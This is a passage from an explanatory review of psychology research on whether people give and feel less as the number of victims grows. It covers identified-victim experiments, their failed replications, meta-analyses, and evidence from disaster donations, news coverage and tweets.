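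Moche and colleagues reported that the difference between $39 and $75 was not significant (p = 0.24), and described these participants as insensitive to quantity. But their test estimated random variation from all the participants, including the half who had first answered a question about the pictured children. Some of that half offered huge sums, which raised the estimate. The published means and standard deviations put the difference between the two groups who were not asked the question at almost four standard errors. So people probably did offer more for 200 children, though a few large offers may account for much of the difference. The average offer still only about doubled for ten times as many children, which is psychophysical numbing and the opposite of compassion fade.

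Small studies continue to give mixed results. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* (2022), 60 people watched an immersive film about threats to sea turtles. Those who saw one victim gave $2.90 on average, and those who saw seven gave $1.86. The difference is significant by itself (t = 2.13), but would not be after a full correction for the six measures the researchers compared. Lee (2022), in *Investigating the Effect of Compassion Fade in Volunteer Tourism*, found that attitudes changed little when an advert featuring one named boy also mentioned "millions of other children just like him". That study divided 162 people among nine adverts, some about elephants or trees, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

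### Results across many studies

The main attempt to combine this research is *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. Across these studies, both the intention to help and actual helping were lower for larger groups of victims. People also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group, and expected their help to have less impact. But group size had no significant effect on empathetic concern, the feeling people have for the victims themselves.

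Butts and colleagues' study is the best evidence that giving falls, and it also casts doubt on the usual explanation. If concern for the victims stays about the same, "compassion fade" is a misleading name for the drop in giving. The decline in how good people expect to feel agrees with Västfjäll and colleagues' results, but the role of perceived impact conflicts with their finding that students' doubts about making a difference did not explain the lower donations. Butts and colleagues also examined whether the pattern varied with the total number of victims in a disaster and with the certainty, duration and severity of the threat.

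The average may overstate the effect because the studies behind it were small, with about 140 people each. An experiment with 70 people in each of two groups needs a difference of nearly half a standard deviation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is almost twice the difference in Västfjäll and colleagues' second experiment. Small experiments that reach significance therefore tend to overstate the effect. If experiments without significant results were also less likely to be published, the average would overstate it further. Hart's and Hagman's three experiments together had nearly 3,200 participants, about a quarter as many as the whole meta-analysis, and none found a significant fall in feeling or giving.

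### Flattening and falling

The claim that responses flatten is well supported. None of these experiments found that giving rose even roughly in proportion to the number of victims. Their design partly explains this. A student with 70 crowns who gives 25 to one child cannot give 200 to eight, and equal donations were reasonable in the panda experiment because the total sum needed was the same. But the Swedish students typically kept well over half their money, so they could have given more. The kindergarten appeal had no limit, and donations still lagged far behind the number of children.

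The evidence that giving falls in absolute terms is much weaker. It is strongest when people judge a single appeal at a time and see a few victims who are named, photographed and unrelated. Even then, a second child reduced real donations by only about an eighth. The pattern may reverse when people can see several appeals together. Meier's *Compassion for all* found a positive effect of group size on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The evidence that sympathy itself falls is weaker still, since Butts and colleagues found no significant effect and Hagman and colleagues found an increase.

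The experiments that gave every victim a name and a face included at most eight victims, so they can't show whether feeling eventually collapses at larger numbers, as it does on Slovic's falling curve. Hart and colleagues compared one named mother with millions of unnamed ones and found neither a collapse nor an increase.

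## Does one identified person move people more than many unnamed ones?

In a 1968 essay on the economics of preventing deaths, Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives, which belong to particular people in danger, from statistical lives. A statistical life is one that a safety measure is expected to save, though nobody can say in advance whose it will be. Schelling wrote that an individual's death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this feeling disappears when the death is statistical.

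A common example is Jessica McClure ("Baby Jessica"), who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) suggests that the money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. In several early experiments, people gave about twice as much to one identified child as to a group of identified children or in response to statistics. But two replications published in 2024 found no effect, and the average effect across studies is close to zero.

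### Identity without a name or a face

In 1997, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein listed four differences that might explain why an identified victim, such as Baby Jessica, moves people more than a statistical one. An identified victim is more vivid. Her danger is certain, while a statistical victim's is only probable. She is already in trouble when people decide whether to help, so questions of blame and responsibility are more prominent. Finally, she is a group of one, so a rescue saves the whole group, whereas a safety measure usually saves a tiny share of the people at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for this last explanation, known as proportion dominance.

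Names and photographs also make it hard to isolate the effect of identification. If an appeal describes a seven-year-old girl, donors may give more because they feel for young girls, even if identification itself has no effect. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about who the victim was and varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

In their laboratory experiment, students each received tokens worth $10, and half then lost theirs by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those whose recipient was already determined gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others (p = 0.02). About the same proportion of each group gave something, but 46 percent of that group gave at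 least half their money, compared with 19 percent of the other.

In a field experiment, 234 people at the airport, shopping centres and other public places in Pittsburgh earned $5 for completing a survey. They then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families on the waiting list. Some people read that the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and others read that it would choose one later. Neither group learned which family it was. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not (p = 0.05).

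These experiments are unusually clean because the money was real and the number of recipients was the same in each version. But the results are not especially strong statistically, and they don't show that feeling caused the difference. When Small and Loewenstein gave the Habitat letters to another 42 students, sympathy and sense of responsibility for the family didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Those students weren't deciding about real money, which may have made them less engaged. The experiments also didn't test whether people prefer one victim to many.

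### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments on identified victims compared an appeal for one girl with an appeal about millions of people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children, to be put in a sealed envelope. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali whose story later researchers reused, and said any donation would go to her. The other gave statistics, such as three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately.

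The researchers also wanted to know whether people would give more consistently if they understood the effect. In the first experiment, which had 121 participants, half began with a short lesson. It explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, and used Baby Jessica as an example. In the fourth experiment, with 165 participants, some people first answered arithmetic questions, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute would travel in 360 seconds. Others answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". The average donations in these experiments, and in a third described below, were:

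| What people did before reading the appeal | Appeal for Rokia | Appeal with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First experiment: lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third experiment: no lesson | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Fourth experiment: questions about feelings | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| Fourth experiment: arithmetic | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

The lesson made people consistent by cutting donations to Rokia by more than half, while donations to the statistical victims barely changed. Small and colleagues concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". They argued that deliberate thought can weaken an existing feeling but can't easily create one for victims who evoke little feeling.

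Participants might instead have taken the lesson that people give more to individuals as a hint that they give too much. Small and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where all 99 participants received the lesson but half read a version saying that people react *less* strongly to statistics. Average donations ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the four groups, and neither the wording nor the type of victim made a significant difference. This only partly rules out the explanation, because the experiment had about 25 people in each group and could have missed a fairly large difference, and because both wordings tell people that their giving is inconsistent.

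The third experiment, with 159 participants, added an appeal that combined Rokia's photograph and story with the statistics. This appeal raised $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for the one about Rokia alone. The statistics may have made people rely less on their feelings. They may also have reminded people of the millions their money would not reach, making a donation seem too small to matter.

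The arithmetic questions were meant to separate these two explanations, because they encourage calculation without mentioning other victims. After doing arithmetic, people gave Rokia about half as much as people who had answered questions about their feelings. The experiment had no group without a questionnaire, so on its own it can't show whether arithmetic lowered donations or thinking about feelings raised them. But the $2.34 people gave after the feelings questions is close to what Rokia received in the third experiment, which had no such questionnaire, so the difference was probably mostly due to arithmetic lowering donations.

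These results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, because Rokia's appeal raised much more in two separate samples and again among those who had answered questions about feelings. It is harder to tell what caused the difference, because the appeals differed in almost everything. Rokia's had a photograph, a personal story, a single victim and a promise about where the money would go, while the other was a list of facts about several countries. Hart and colleagues used the same text for one victim and for many, and found no significant difference in donations. In the original experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics (p = 0.18), although sympathy was supposed to be the reason they gave more.

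### One child or eight, with and without photographs

Researchers have to vary both identity and number to separate their effects. Kogut and Ritov (2005) did this in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, with students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Their appeals concerned either one or eight sick children whose lives depended on a new drug. In every version, the drug would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) and would treat all the children or none. This kept the proportion saved the same, so proportion dominance could not explain the results.

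In the first experiment, 247 students said how much they would give in response to appeals that identified the children to different degrees. Some appeals mentioned only that a child was sick, while others added an age, an age and a name, or an age, a name and a photograph. For a single child, only the version with the photograph raised significantly more than the version with no details. For eight children, the details made no significant difference.

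A second experiment, with 112 students, kept only the extremes. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, then ran the same four-way comparison with 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels and could donate real money. A smaller experiment with real money included only identified children. The mean donations in shekels were:

| Experiment | Donations | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
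|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 students | Hypothetical | 83.9 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| 112 students | Hypothetical | 52.9 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| 78 students | Real | 6.4 | – | 3.2 | – |
| 153 students | Real | 10.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

Each complete row shows the singularity effect: identification raised donations to one child but not to eight. In the larger experiment with real money, identifying the eight children significantly lowered donations, which surprised Kogut and Ritov. These results give little support to a general preference for one victim over many, because students gave no more to one child than to eight when the children were unidentified.

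Kogut and Ritov also asked the students how they felt. In the second hypothetical experiment, average distress was 5.3 out of 7 for the single identified child and between 4.0 and 4.4 in the other groups. Students who reported more distress offered more money, and controlling for distress weakened the singularity effect to marginal significance (p = 0.077). Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ significantly, so students may have offered more for the single identified child partly to relieve their own distress. The evidence is inconsistent, however, because sympathy did follow the same pattern as donations in a later experiment about gifted children from poor families.

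The cost per child doesn't seem to explain why students offered more to one identified child. The total was the same in every appeal, so a child in the group of eight needed only an eighth as much money as a child alone, and students might have thought eight families could raise the sum by themselves. But when Kogut and Ritov asked another 166 students how likely the appeal was to succeed, the answers hardly differed between versions. They then made the cost per child equal, and students still offered more to one identified child than to eight (38.6 shekels against 27.9).

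The preference for the single child disappeared when students could compare the child with a group. In an experiment with real money, people who saw only one appeal gave an average of 9.5 shekels to a single identified child and 5.6 to a group of seven. When others saw both appeals and could give to either or both, they split their money fairly evenly. Those who saw both but could give to only one gave an average of 5.3 shekels to the group and 2.3 to the single child. Having seen both appeals, most people in this last group presumably thought that seven lives were more important. But people who saw both appeals gave less in total, on average, than those who saw only the single child.

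### The average across studies

In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on identified victims. The average correlation between identification and helping was 0.05. That is a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, or about 20 cents in an experiment like the one with Rokia, where the actual difference was $1.66. The three most statistically powerful studies found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

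Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed the data to allow for unpublished experiments that found no effect. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the average correlation fell to 0.002, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

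Identifying a victim could still have an effect in particular circumstances, even if the average effect is close to zero. Adding a name to an appeal may do nothing while adding a photograph of a child in danger does a good deal, and very large studies that only added a name would then pull the average towards zero. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow effect, but not of the broad claim the meta-analysis tested, that people generally help identified victims more.

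### Two failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also tried to replicate the experiments with Rokia. Theirs was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea without copying the whole procedure. One important change was that the donations were hypothetical. They found no identifiable-victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives an estimate that identification explained 0.0 percent of the variation in donations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.3 percent. The corresponding figure in the first of the original experiments was 6 percent. The top of the new interval corresponds to a difference in donations of only about 0.11 standard deviations.

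This result also weakens the conclusion that teaching people about the effect makes them callous. In the original experiments, the lesson only reduced the extra money that Rokia received, and if people wouldn't have given her extra, there is nothing for it to reduce. A defender of the original experiments could point out that imaginary donations cost nothing, while participants in Pennsylvania were giving away money they had just earned.

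Majumder and colleagues stayed closer to their original, the hypothetical experiment in which Kogut and Ritov had tested 112 students. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,835, with about 230 people in each group. Participants read much the same story about one sick child or eight, and then imagined that they had earned $5 and could donate some of it. The average offers were:

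| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Unidentified | $2.85 | $2.70 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Average distress was also nearly the same in all four groups, between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7. For a single child, the confidence interval excludes a benefit from identification larger than about 0.13 standard deviations. People who felt more distress offered more money, as in the original study, but seeing a photograph of one child didn't increase distress.

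The photographs are the best reason to doubt this replication. Kogut and Ritov shared the pictures they had used, but warned that these were distorted and recommended new ones. Majumder and colleagues used the originals because critics could have blamed any new pictures for a failure to replicate. A distorted face is a weak form of identification, and in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, identification had a significant effect only when it included a photograph.

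The replication's donation scale may also have hidden some differences. Kogut and Ritov let students name any amount, while the replication offered whole dollars from $0 to $5, and many people chose the maximum. But the scale was sensitive enough to detect a difference by nationality. In additional groups, people offered an average of about $2.87 when the appeal described the identified children as American and $2.40 when it described them as Russian.

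These groups also provide a test of Kogut and Ritov's 2005 suggestion that the singularity effect might occur only when the victims belong to the donor's own social group. In the replication, Americans offered $2.94 to a single identified American child, only nine cents more than to a single unidentified child. Belonging to the same group increased donations but did not restore the effect of identification.

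The use of hypothetical donations is a weaker objection here than in the case of Rokia, because the original experiment used them too. But the replication doesn't show whether Kogut and Ritov's real-money experiments, which produced their clearest results, would replicate. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists the replication by Majumder and colleagues as the only one of the original paper, though it may have missed others.

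Majumder and colleagues also summarise other recent findings, which mostly do not support the effect. Moche and Västfjäll found no overall effect of identification in three studies with 1,508 people from several countries. In another project, Moche and colleagues found some sign of a singularity effect in what Swedish participants said they would give, but not in what they actually gave. That makes it harder to argue that the effect would appear if studies used real money. One 2023 paper did find that adding a photograph increased donations, although its results did not fit the singularity effect.

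### When identification may still matter

The broad claim that one identified person moves people more than many unnamed ones is no longer reliable. A good photograph and story may move people more than a dull list of figures, but that could be because the appeal is better written or more interesting. When researchers hold the text constant or test large samples, the difference usually shrinks to almost nothing.

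A narrower claim has better support. People may give more to a single identified child when the child is in urgent need, the appeal includes a clear photograph, and they see no other appeal to compare it with. Kogut and Ritov found this repeatedly among Israeli students, including with real money. The replication used distorted pictures, so it did not fairly test the effect of a clear photograph. Need seems to matter. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment with gifted children, identifying a single child raised offers from 20.5 to 79.6 shekels when the appeal said that the family was poor, but had no significant effect when it did not.

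Culture may also matter. *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll, 2015) compared Bedouin and Western Israeli participants and found that people with more collectivist values, which emphasise mutual dependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. If culture does matter, the students in Jerusalem may not be a good guide to donors elsewhere. Each added condition also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always blame a failed experiment on the wrong victims, pictures or donors.

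The replications of the Rokia and sick-children studies did not test Small and Loewenstein's finding about recipients who have already been chosen, because they compared victims with and without personal details. Two fairly small experiments with real money support that finding, and the difference in the field experiment was 60 cents. That is enough to suggest that identifying a recipient can matter even without personal details, but far too little to explain why the public would send $700,000 for one child in a well.

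## Does the pattern appear in real disasters, news and donations?

Outside the laboratory, people give more after deadlier disasters, but donations rise far less than in proportion to the number of deaths. This is psychophysical numbing, and donation records contain little sign of compassion fade. The effect of the number of deaths on people's feelings is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from the wording of news articles and online posts. Real events also differ in many ways besides the number of victims, including how much news coverage they get and whether a charity asks for money.

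### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

In September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned while his family was trying to reach safety. Photographs of his body on a Turkish beach appeared on front pages around the world. The war in Syria had already killed an estimated 250,000 people in more than four years. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply within days and soon declined, but stayed above their August level for the rest of the month.

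The Swedish Red Cross had been raising money for Syrian refugees since 4 August. Its average daily donations, leaving out single gifts of more than a million crowns, were:

| Period | Swedish crowns per day | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | – |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 times |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 times |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 times (not significant) |

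The number of donations rose more than 100-fold while the average gift shrank, so the increase in money came from additional donations. Some of the effect lasted. The number of people signing up as monthly donors rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January.

The photograph of Alan Kurdi drew people's attention to the war as well as to a single victim, and it appeared when large numbers of refugees were crossing Europe. The response therefore doesn't show that one child moved people more than 250,000 deaths had. A striking picture of a crowded boat might have had a similar effect. Donors also weren't choosing one victim over many, since nobody could still help Alan Kurdi and the money went to refugees in general.

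Donations decline rapidly after appeals for large populations as well as after appeals about one person. In *The donation response to natural disasters*, Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf tracked the daily donations of more than 100,000 people in Britain around six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), a group of thirteen aid charities. In the first week of an appeal, donations to these charities were about eight times their usual level. They were still four to five times that level over the next three weeks, but were nearly back to normal after about ten weeks.

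Smith and colleagues also found that donations rose after the appeal rather than straight after the disaster. In the four cases where they knew the exact date of the disaster, the appeal came three to six days later. Donations hardly rose in between, although the disaster was already in the news. The photograph of Alan Kurdi may have worked partly like an appeal, by giving people an occasion to act.

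Some evidence from elsewhere suggests longer-lasting effects. Audrey Macklin and colleagues surveyed Canadians who had privately sponsored refugees, and 83 percent said the boy's death had influenced them "very" much or "somewhat", according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*. *When neoliberals become activists* reports that people who tweeted about his death were more likely to express solidarity with refugees ten weeks later. Neither finding shows how these people would have behaved without the photograph, and those who tweeted may have cared more to begin with.

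### Do donations follow the number of deaths?

The best evidence that donors respond to scale comes from natural disasters. Evangelidis and Van den Bergh (2013) found in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* that private donations depend on how many people a disaster kills but not on how many survivors it affects. They estimated that donors gave about $9,300 for each death, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*.

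That figure depends heavily on a few disasters. Smith and colleagues reanalysed the data, which cover 381 disasters from 2000 to 2011, 124 of which received private donations. The estimate fell to about $3,900 per death when they left out the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and to about $1,100 when they also left out the 2010 Haiti earthquake. They got more stable results by using the logarithms of deaths and donations, a method that estimates the exponent in the power function introduced earlier.

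| Disasters | Number | Exponent for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with private donations | 124 | 0.47 |
| The same, without four that received large sums | 120 | 0.34 |
| Those with up to 5,778 deaths | 116 | 0.26 |
| Those with more than 5,778 deaths | 8 | 1.51 |
| DEC appeals for natural disasters, 1968–2015 | 33 | 0.30 |

An exponent of 0.47 means that a disaster with ten times as many deaths receives about three times as much money. This is a substantial response to scale, and much steeper than the one in the survey about birds, but the money per death still falls as disasters get larger.

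Among the eight deadliest disasters, donations rose faster than deaths. Psychophysical numbing predicts the opposite, and Slovic expected feeling to collapse at death tolls this high. Eight cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially when they include the tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, but they do count against the idea that enormous death tolls always leave donors unmoved.

Individual disasters vary widely around the average. The DEC raised £97 million after the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines, which killed about 7,400 people. It raised only £19.5 million after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar, which killed about 138,000.

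Evangelidis and Van den Bergh think it is a mistake to focus on deaths, because the people who need aid are the injured, homeless and hungry survivors. The number killed is also a poor guide to the number in need. Across 12,470 disasters, Smith and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two, and none of the twenty deadliest disasters was among the twenty that affected the most people.

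But donors may be less indifferent to survivors than the original analysis suggested. When Smith and colleagues used logarithms, the number of people affected predicted *whether* a disaster received donations about as well as the number killed did, though it predicted the amount less well. They point out that estimates of the number affected are unreliable and hard to compare between disasters, which would make any relationship with donations look weaker than it is.

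Experiments by Evangelidis and Van den Bergh suggest that vague language also contributes to part of the problem. Among more than 900 participants, people were more willing to donate when they read that many survivors were "homeless" rather than "affected", according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. People also gave priority to survivors after comparing two earthquakes, one that killed 4,500 and affected 7,500, and another with the figures reversed. Official aid may be better directed, as *Humanitarian need drives multilateral disaster aid* (Dellmuth, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that United Nations aid after climate-related disasters follows need.

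Total donations can't show how an individual responds to a higher death toll. Each donor might give £20 whatever the toll, and the total would still rise if news of deadlier disasters reached more people. David Strömberg's work on US government disaster relief suggests that news coverage matters a great deal. Deadlier disasters were more likely to receive aid, but deaths also affect coverage. To separate the effect of deaths from that of coverage, he used the fact that disasters get less coverage when they coincide with other big stories, such as the Olympics. After he allowed for coverage, the number of deaths had no significant effect on whether the government sent aid, though the number of people affected still did.

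### Which disasters make the news

News coverage increases with the number of deaths, at least for natural disasters. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. For 3,769 disasters, they measured how much more the press in other countries wrote about the affected country over the next three days. Deaths were among the strongest predictors of the increase, which was much larger for disasters that killed more than about 20 people.

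Coverage also depended on the kind of disaster and where it happened. Coverage of a country rose by 7.4 percent on average after an earthquake, but showed no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage in Germany as one killing 43 in Italy. In India, a storm killing 45 people in Bangladesh would get as much as one killing 100 in Italy. Deaths raised coverage more when the two countries' people had closer social ties. Even with those ties included, the model explained only about 19 percent of the variation in coverage.

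Older research on American television found larger distortions. Thomas Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster in Africa would have to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to get the same coverage, according to Our World in Data's *how many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy*. William Adams studied 35 disasters from 1972 to 1985 and found that more deaths did not necessarily mean more airtime, according to Defense One's *In War and Tragedy, How the US Media Prioritizes Death* (2014). Every disaster he studied had killed at least 300 people, so he could not have detected a threshold as low as 20.

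News coverage also poorly reflects how many people die from different causes. Calvin Isch compared 14 causes using 823,406 American news articles and found that the press gave too much attention to sensational risks such as homicide and terrorism and too little to chronic ones, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. Someone who relied on the news would therefore have some idea of which earthquake was worse, but a misleading picture of what kills most people.

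### Emotional words and large death tolls

The wording of news articles becomes very slightly less negative as death tolls rise. For *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues collected more than 118,000 texts from *New York Times* articles, online news and Reddit comments, each containing a number followed by one of 130 phrases about death, such as "people died". They removed the numbers and death phrases, then scored the remaining words using volunteers' earlier ratings of those words, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive).

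In both news collections, articles about 10 to 99 deaths had the most negative wording. Among articles that mentioned deaths, those about 1,000 or more had the least negative wording. On Reddit, the main analysis found no significant trend (p = 0.37). In both the news and Reddit texts, words associated with fear and anger were less common in texts about 1,000 or more deaths than in those about one to nine. Sadness followed no consistent pattern, which fits poorly with a theory about the loss of compassion.

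The effect in the news is also tiny. After allowing for the type of event, Bhatia and colleagues' estimates imply that an increase from one death to a million would raise the average score of an article by about 0.04 points in the *New York Times* and 0.06 in online news. Mentioning terrorism lowered it by 0.08 or 0.09.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly measure what a writer feels or why the writer chose the subject. Journalists also have to follow editorial conventions. An article about ten deaths is often a report from the scene, whereas one about a million may discuss history, public health or foreign policy, and would use calmer language even if its author were deeply upset. The results are therefore weak evidence of what writers feel, but they may be better evidence of what readers encounter. If articles about mass death use less emotional language,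 they may also arouse less emotion.

### Tweets during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic seems a natural test of numbing, since people followed a rising death toll for months. Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, counted words such as "panic", "grief" and "hate" in about 120 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020 to June 2021. The use of negative words fell over the period, both in total and per tweet. It kept falling at the end of 2020, while deaths in the United States were rising sharply.

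Vargas and colleagues attribute the decline in negative feeling during that surge to psychophysical numbing. But psychophysical numbing would only slow the rise in negative feeling. A fall would require compassion fade or some other cause, and several were plausible. Vaccination began in December 2020, and Vargas and colleagues conclude that it played a crucial role. People had also had nine months to get used to the pandemic.

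Habituation, or getting used to a threat, is different from insensitivity to its size. Someone who has heard about deaths every day for a year may feel less than at the start even if the daily number never changes. During the pandemic, the cumulative death toll and the time people had lived with the threat rose together, so a single trend over time can't separate their effects. A better test would compare people who had followed the news for the same length of time in places with very different death rates.

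The word counts are also a rough measure. The list includes "feel", "mind" and "mood", which aren't always negative. The tweets came from many countries, while the deaths counted were American. People may also have been tweeting about different things, such as vaccine appointments instead of lockdowns.

### Does numbing explain inaction over genocide?

Slovic argues that numbing helps explain why governments and the public repeatedly fail to stop genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people died in 100 days. The United Nations Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270 during the killings, although the force's commander believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of lives.

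Slovic argues that simpler explanations are insufficient. People gave generously after the 2004 tsunami, so they don't care only about victims who live nearby or look like them. Governments also failed to take much safer steps than sending soldiers, such as bombing the radio stations that were coordinating the killing, so fear of losing soldiers is not enough to explain their inaction. He cites the journalist Samantha Power, who wrote that the atrocities governments knew about "remained abstract and remote".

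Power's work also supports a political explanation. She found that no American president had made preventing genocide a priority, and that none had suffered politically for failing to do so. Slovic attributes this to public indifference, but voters can be distressed by deaths abroad and still choose a president on other grounds. Leaders may also have strategic reasons for staying out. In June 2016, 51 State Department officials urged the Obama administration to use military force against the Syrian government, citing more than 400,000 deaths. Those officials were evidently not numb to the deaths, but the administration had to weigh their case against the risk of conflict with Russia, which repeatedly vetoed action on Syria in the Security Council.

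Officials have to justify their decisions, and national security is usually easier to defend than protecting foreigners. They may therefore give security more weight in a decision than they would if asked about their values. Psychologists call this the prominence effect, and it could produce inaction even among people who feel strongly about the victims.

The response to the tsunami is also hard to reconcile with Slovic's account. The tsunami killed about 250,000 people, and the death toll in Darfur, in western Sudan, was in the hundreds of thousands. If large numbers numb people, both should have done so. Yet the DEC raised £392 million after the tsunami and £35 million in its Sudan appeal five months earlier. The evening news programmes of the three main American networks gave Darfur a combined 26 minutes in 2004.

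Slovic could reply that the tsunami produced dramatic footage and Darfur did not, which fits his view that images arouse feeling. But the difference would then come from the pictures rather than the number of victims, and politics affects which pictures exist, since a government killing its own people has good reason to keep cameras away. Power's historical cases can't settle the matter, because she judged the American response inadequate in every genocide she examined. To test the theory, researchers would also need cases in which governments did intervene. Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, make the more cautious claim that insensitivity to large numbers explains such failures "in part".

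The public was not completely indifferent to Rwanda, either. The Disasters Emergency Committee's appeal of May 1994 raised £37 million, more than twice as much as any of its earlier appeals. Donors could not send troops, but they could send money without waiting for a government to act.

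## Why does feeling fail to keep pace with numbers?

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for why people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. People may be unable to picture a crowd the way they can picture one person. Their feelings may depend on whether anyone is suffering but not on how many. They may hold back feelings they expect to burden them. Or they may judge each death toll by comparing it with others they remember. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each is supported by only a few experiments.

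### Predicted and actual feelings

People generally expect a deadlier event to upset them more. Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James tested this in a 2008 study, which Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes. Half the participants, the "forecasters", read a short summary of a newspaper article about either five or 10,000 deaths and predicted, on a scale from one to nine, how sad the full article would make them. The other half, the "experiencers", read the full article. Forecasters predicted more sadness for 10,000 deaths than for five, but the experiencers' sadness barely differed between the two death tolls.

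This suggests that people think 10,000 deaths should sadden them more than five, and expect that they will. But the number has little effect on how they feel when they read the news.

However, the forecasters read a short summary in which the death toll was one of very few facts, while the other group read a full article with many other details to attend to. Forecasters may have responded to the number partly because they had little else to go on. Actual feelings also sometimes rise with the number of victims. Hagman and colleagues found more compassion for eight children than for one.

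### Picturing one person and many

Slovic argues that people can't picture a large number of victims, so the number doesn't hold their attention or arouse the feeling that would move them to help. This would also explain why a thousand deaths and a million can feel alike, since people can't picture either.

Even a few victims might arouse less feeling than one because of how people perceive groups. David Hamilton and Steven Sherman argued that people see an individual as a coherent unit and a group as something looser, so they think harder about the individual and take that person's perspective more readily. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) compare this idea to hearing, though they go on to argue against it. The ear responds only to certain frequencies, and emotion may similarly respond to individuals but not to groups. The idea fits Västfjäll and colleagues' finding that students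 offered as much to eight children from one family as to a single child.

In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020), Ye, Heldmann, Slovic and colleagues looked for such a limit in the brain. They scanned 21 German speakers in their twenties as an actor read them 20 short stories in the style of a radio newscast. Some stories were neutral, such as one about a museum guide copying artwork, and others were very distressing, such as one about a rape. Each story involved either one person or many. Half the stories about many people gave a number, between 24 and 50,000, and the rest used words such as "numerous".

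Three of the regions they examined responded differently:

| Brain region | What earlier research links it to | Response to the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Taking another person's perspective | More active for one person than for many, in both neutral and distressing stories |
| Right anterior insula | Sharing another person's feelings | Differed between distressing and neutral stories, but not significantly between one person and many |
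| Middle cingulate cortex | Understanding other people's thoughts and intentions | More active for one person than for many, but only in distressing stories |

Ye and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex may be a "neural marker" of indifference to mass suffering, which goes well beyond their results. This region also responded differently to stories about one person and stories about many when nobody in them was suffering, while the region most closely linked to shared feeling showed no significant effect of number. A story about one person contains more of a single person's actions and thoughts to follow. The researchers did not measure whether anyone wanted to help, and with only 20 stories, differences between particular stories could have affected the results. The study does support one step in the explanation, that people take the perspective of one person more readily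 than that of many, but it is still unclear whether this makes them feel less for the many.

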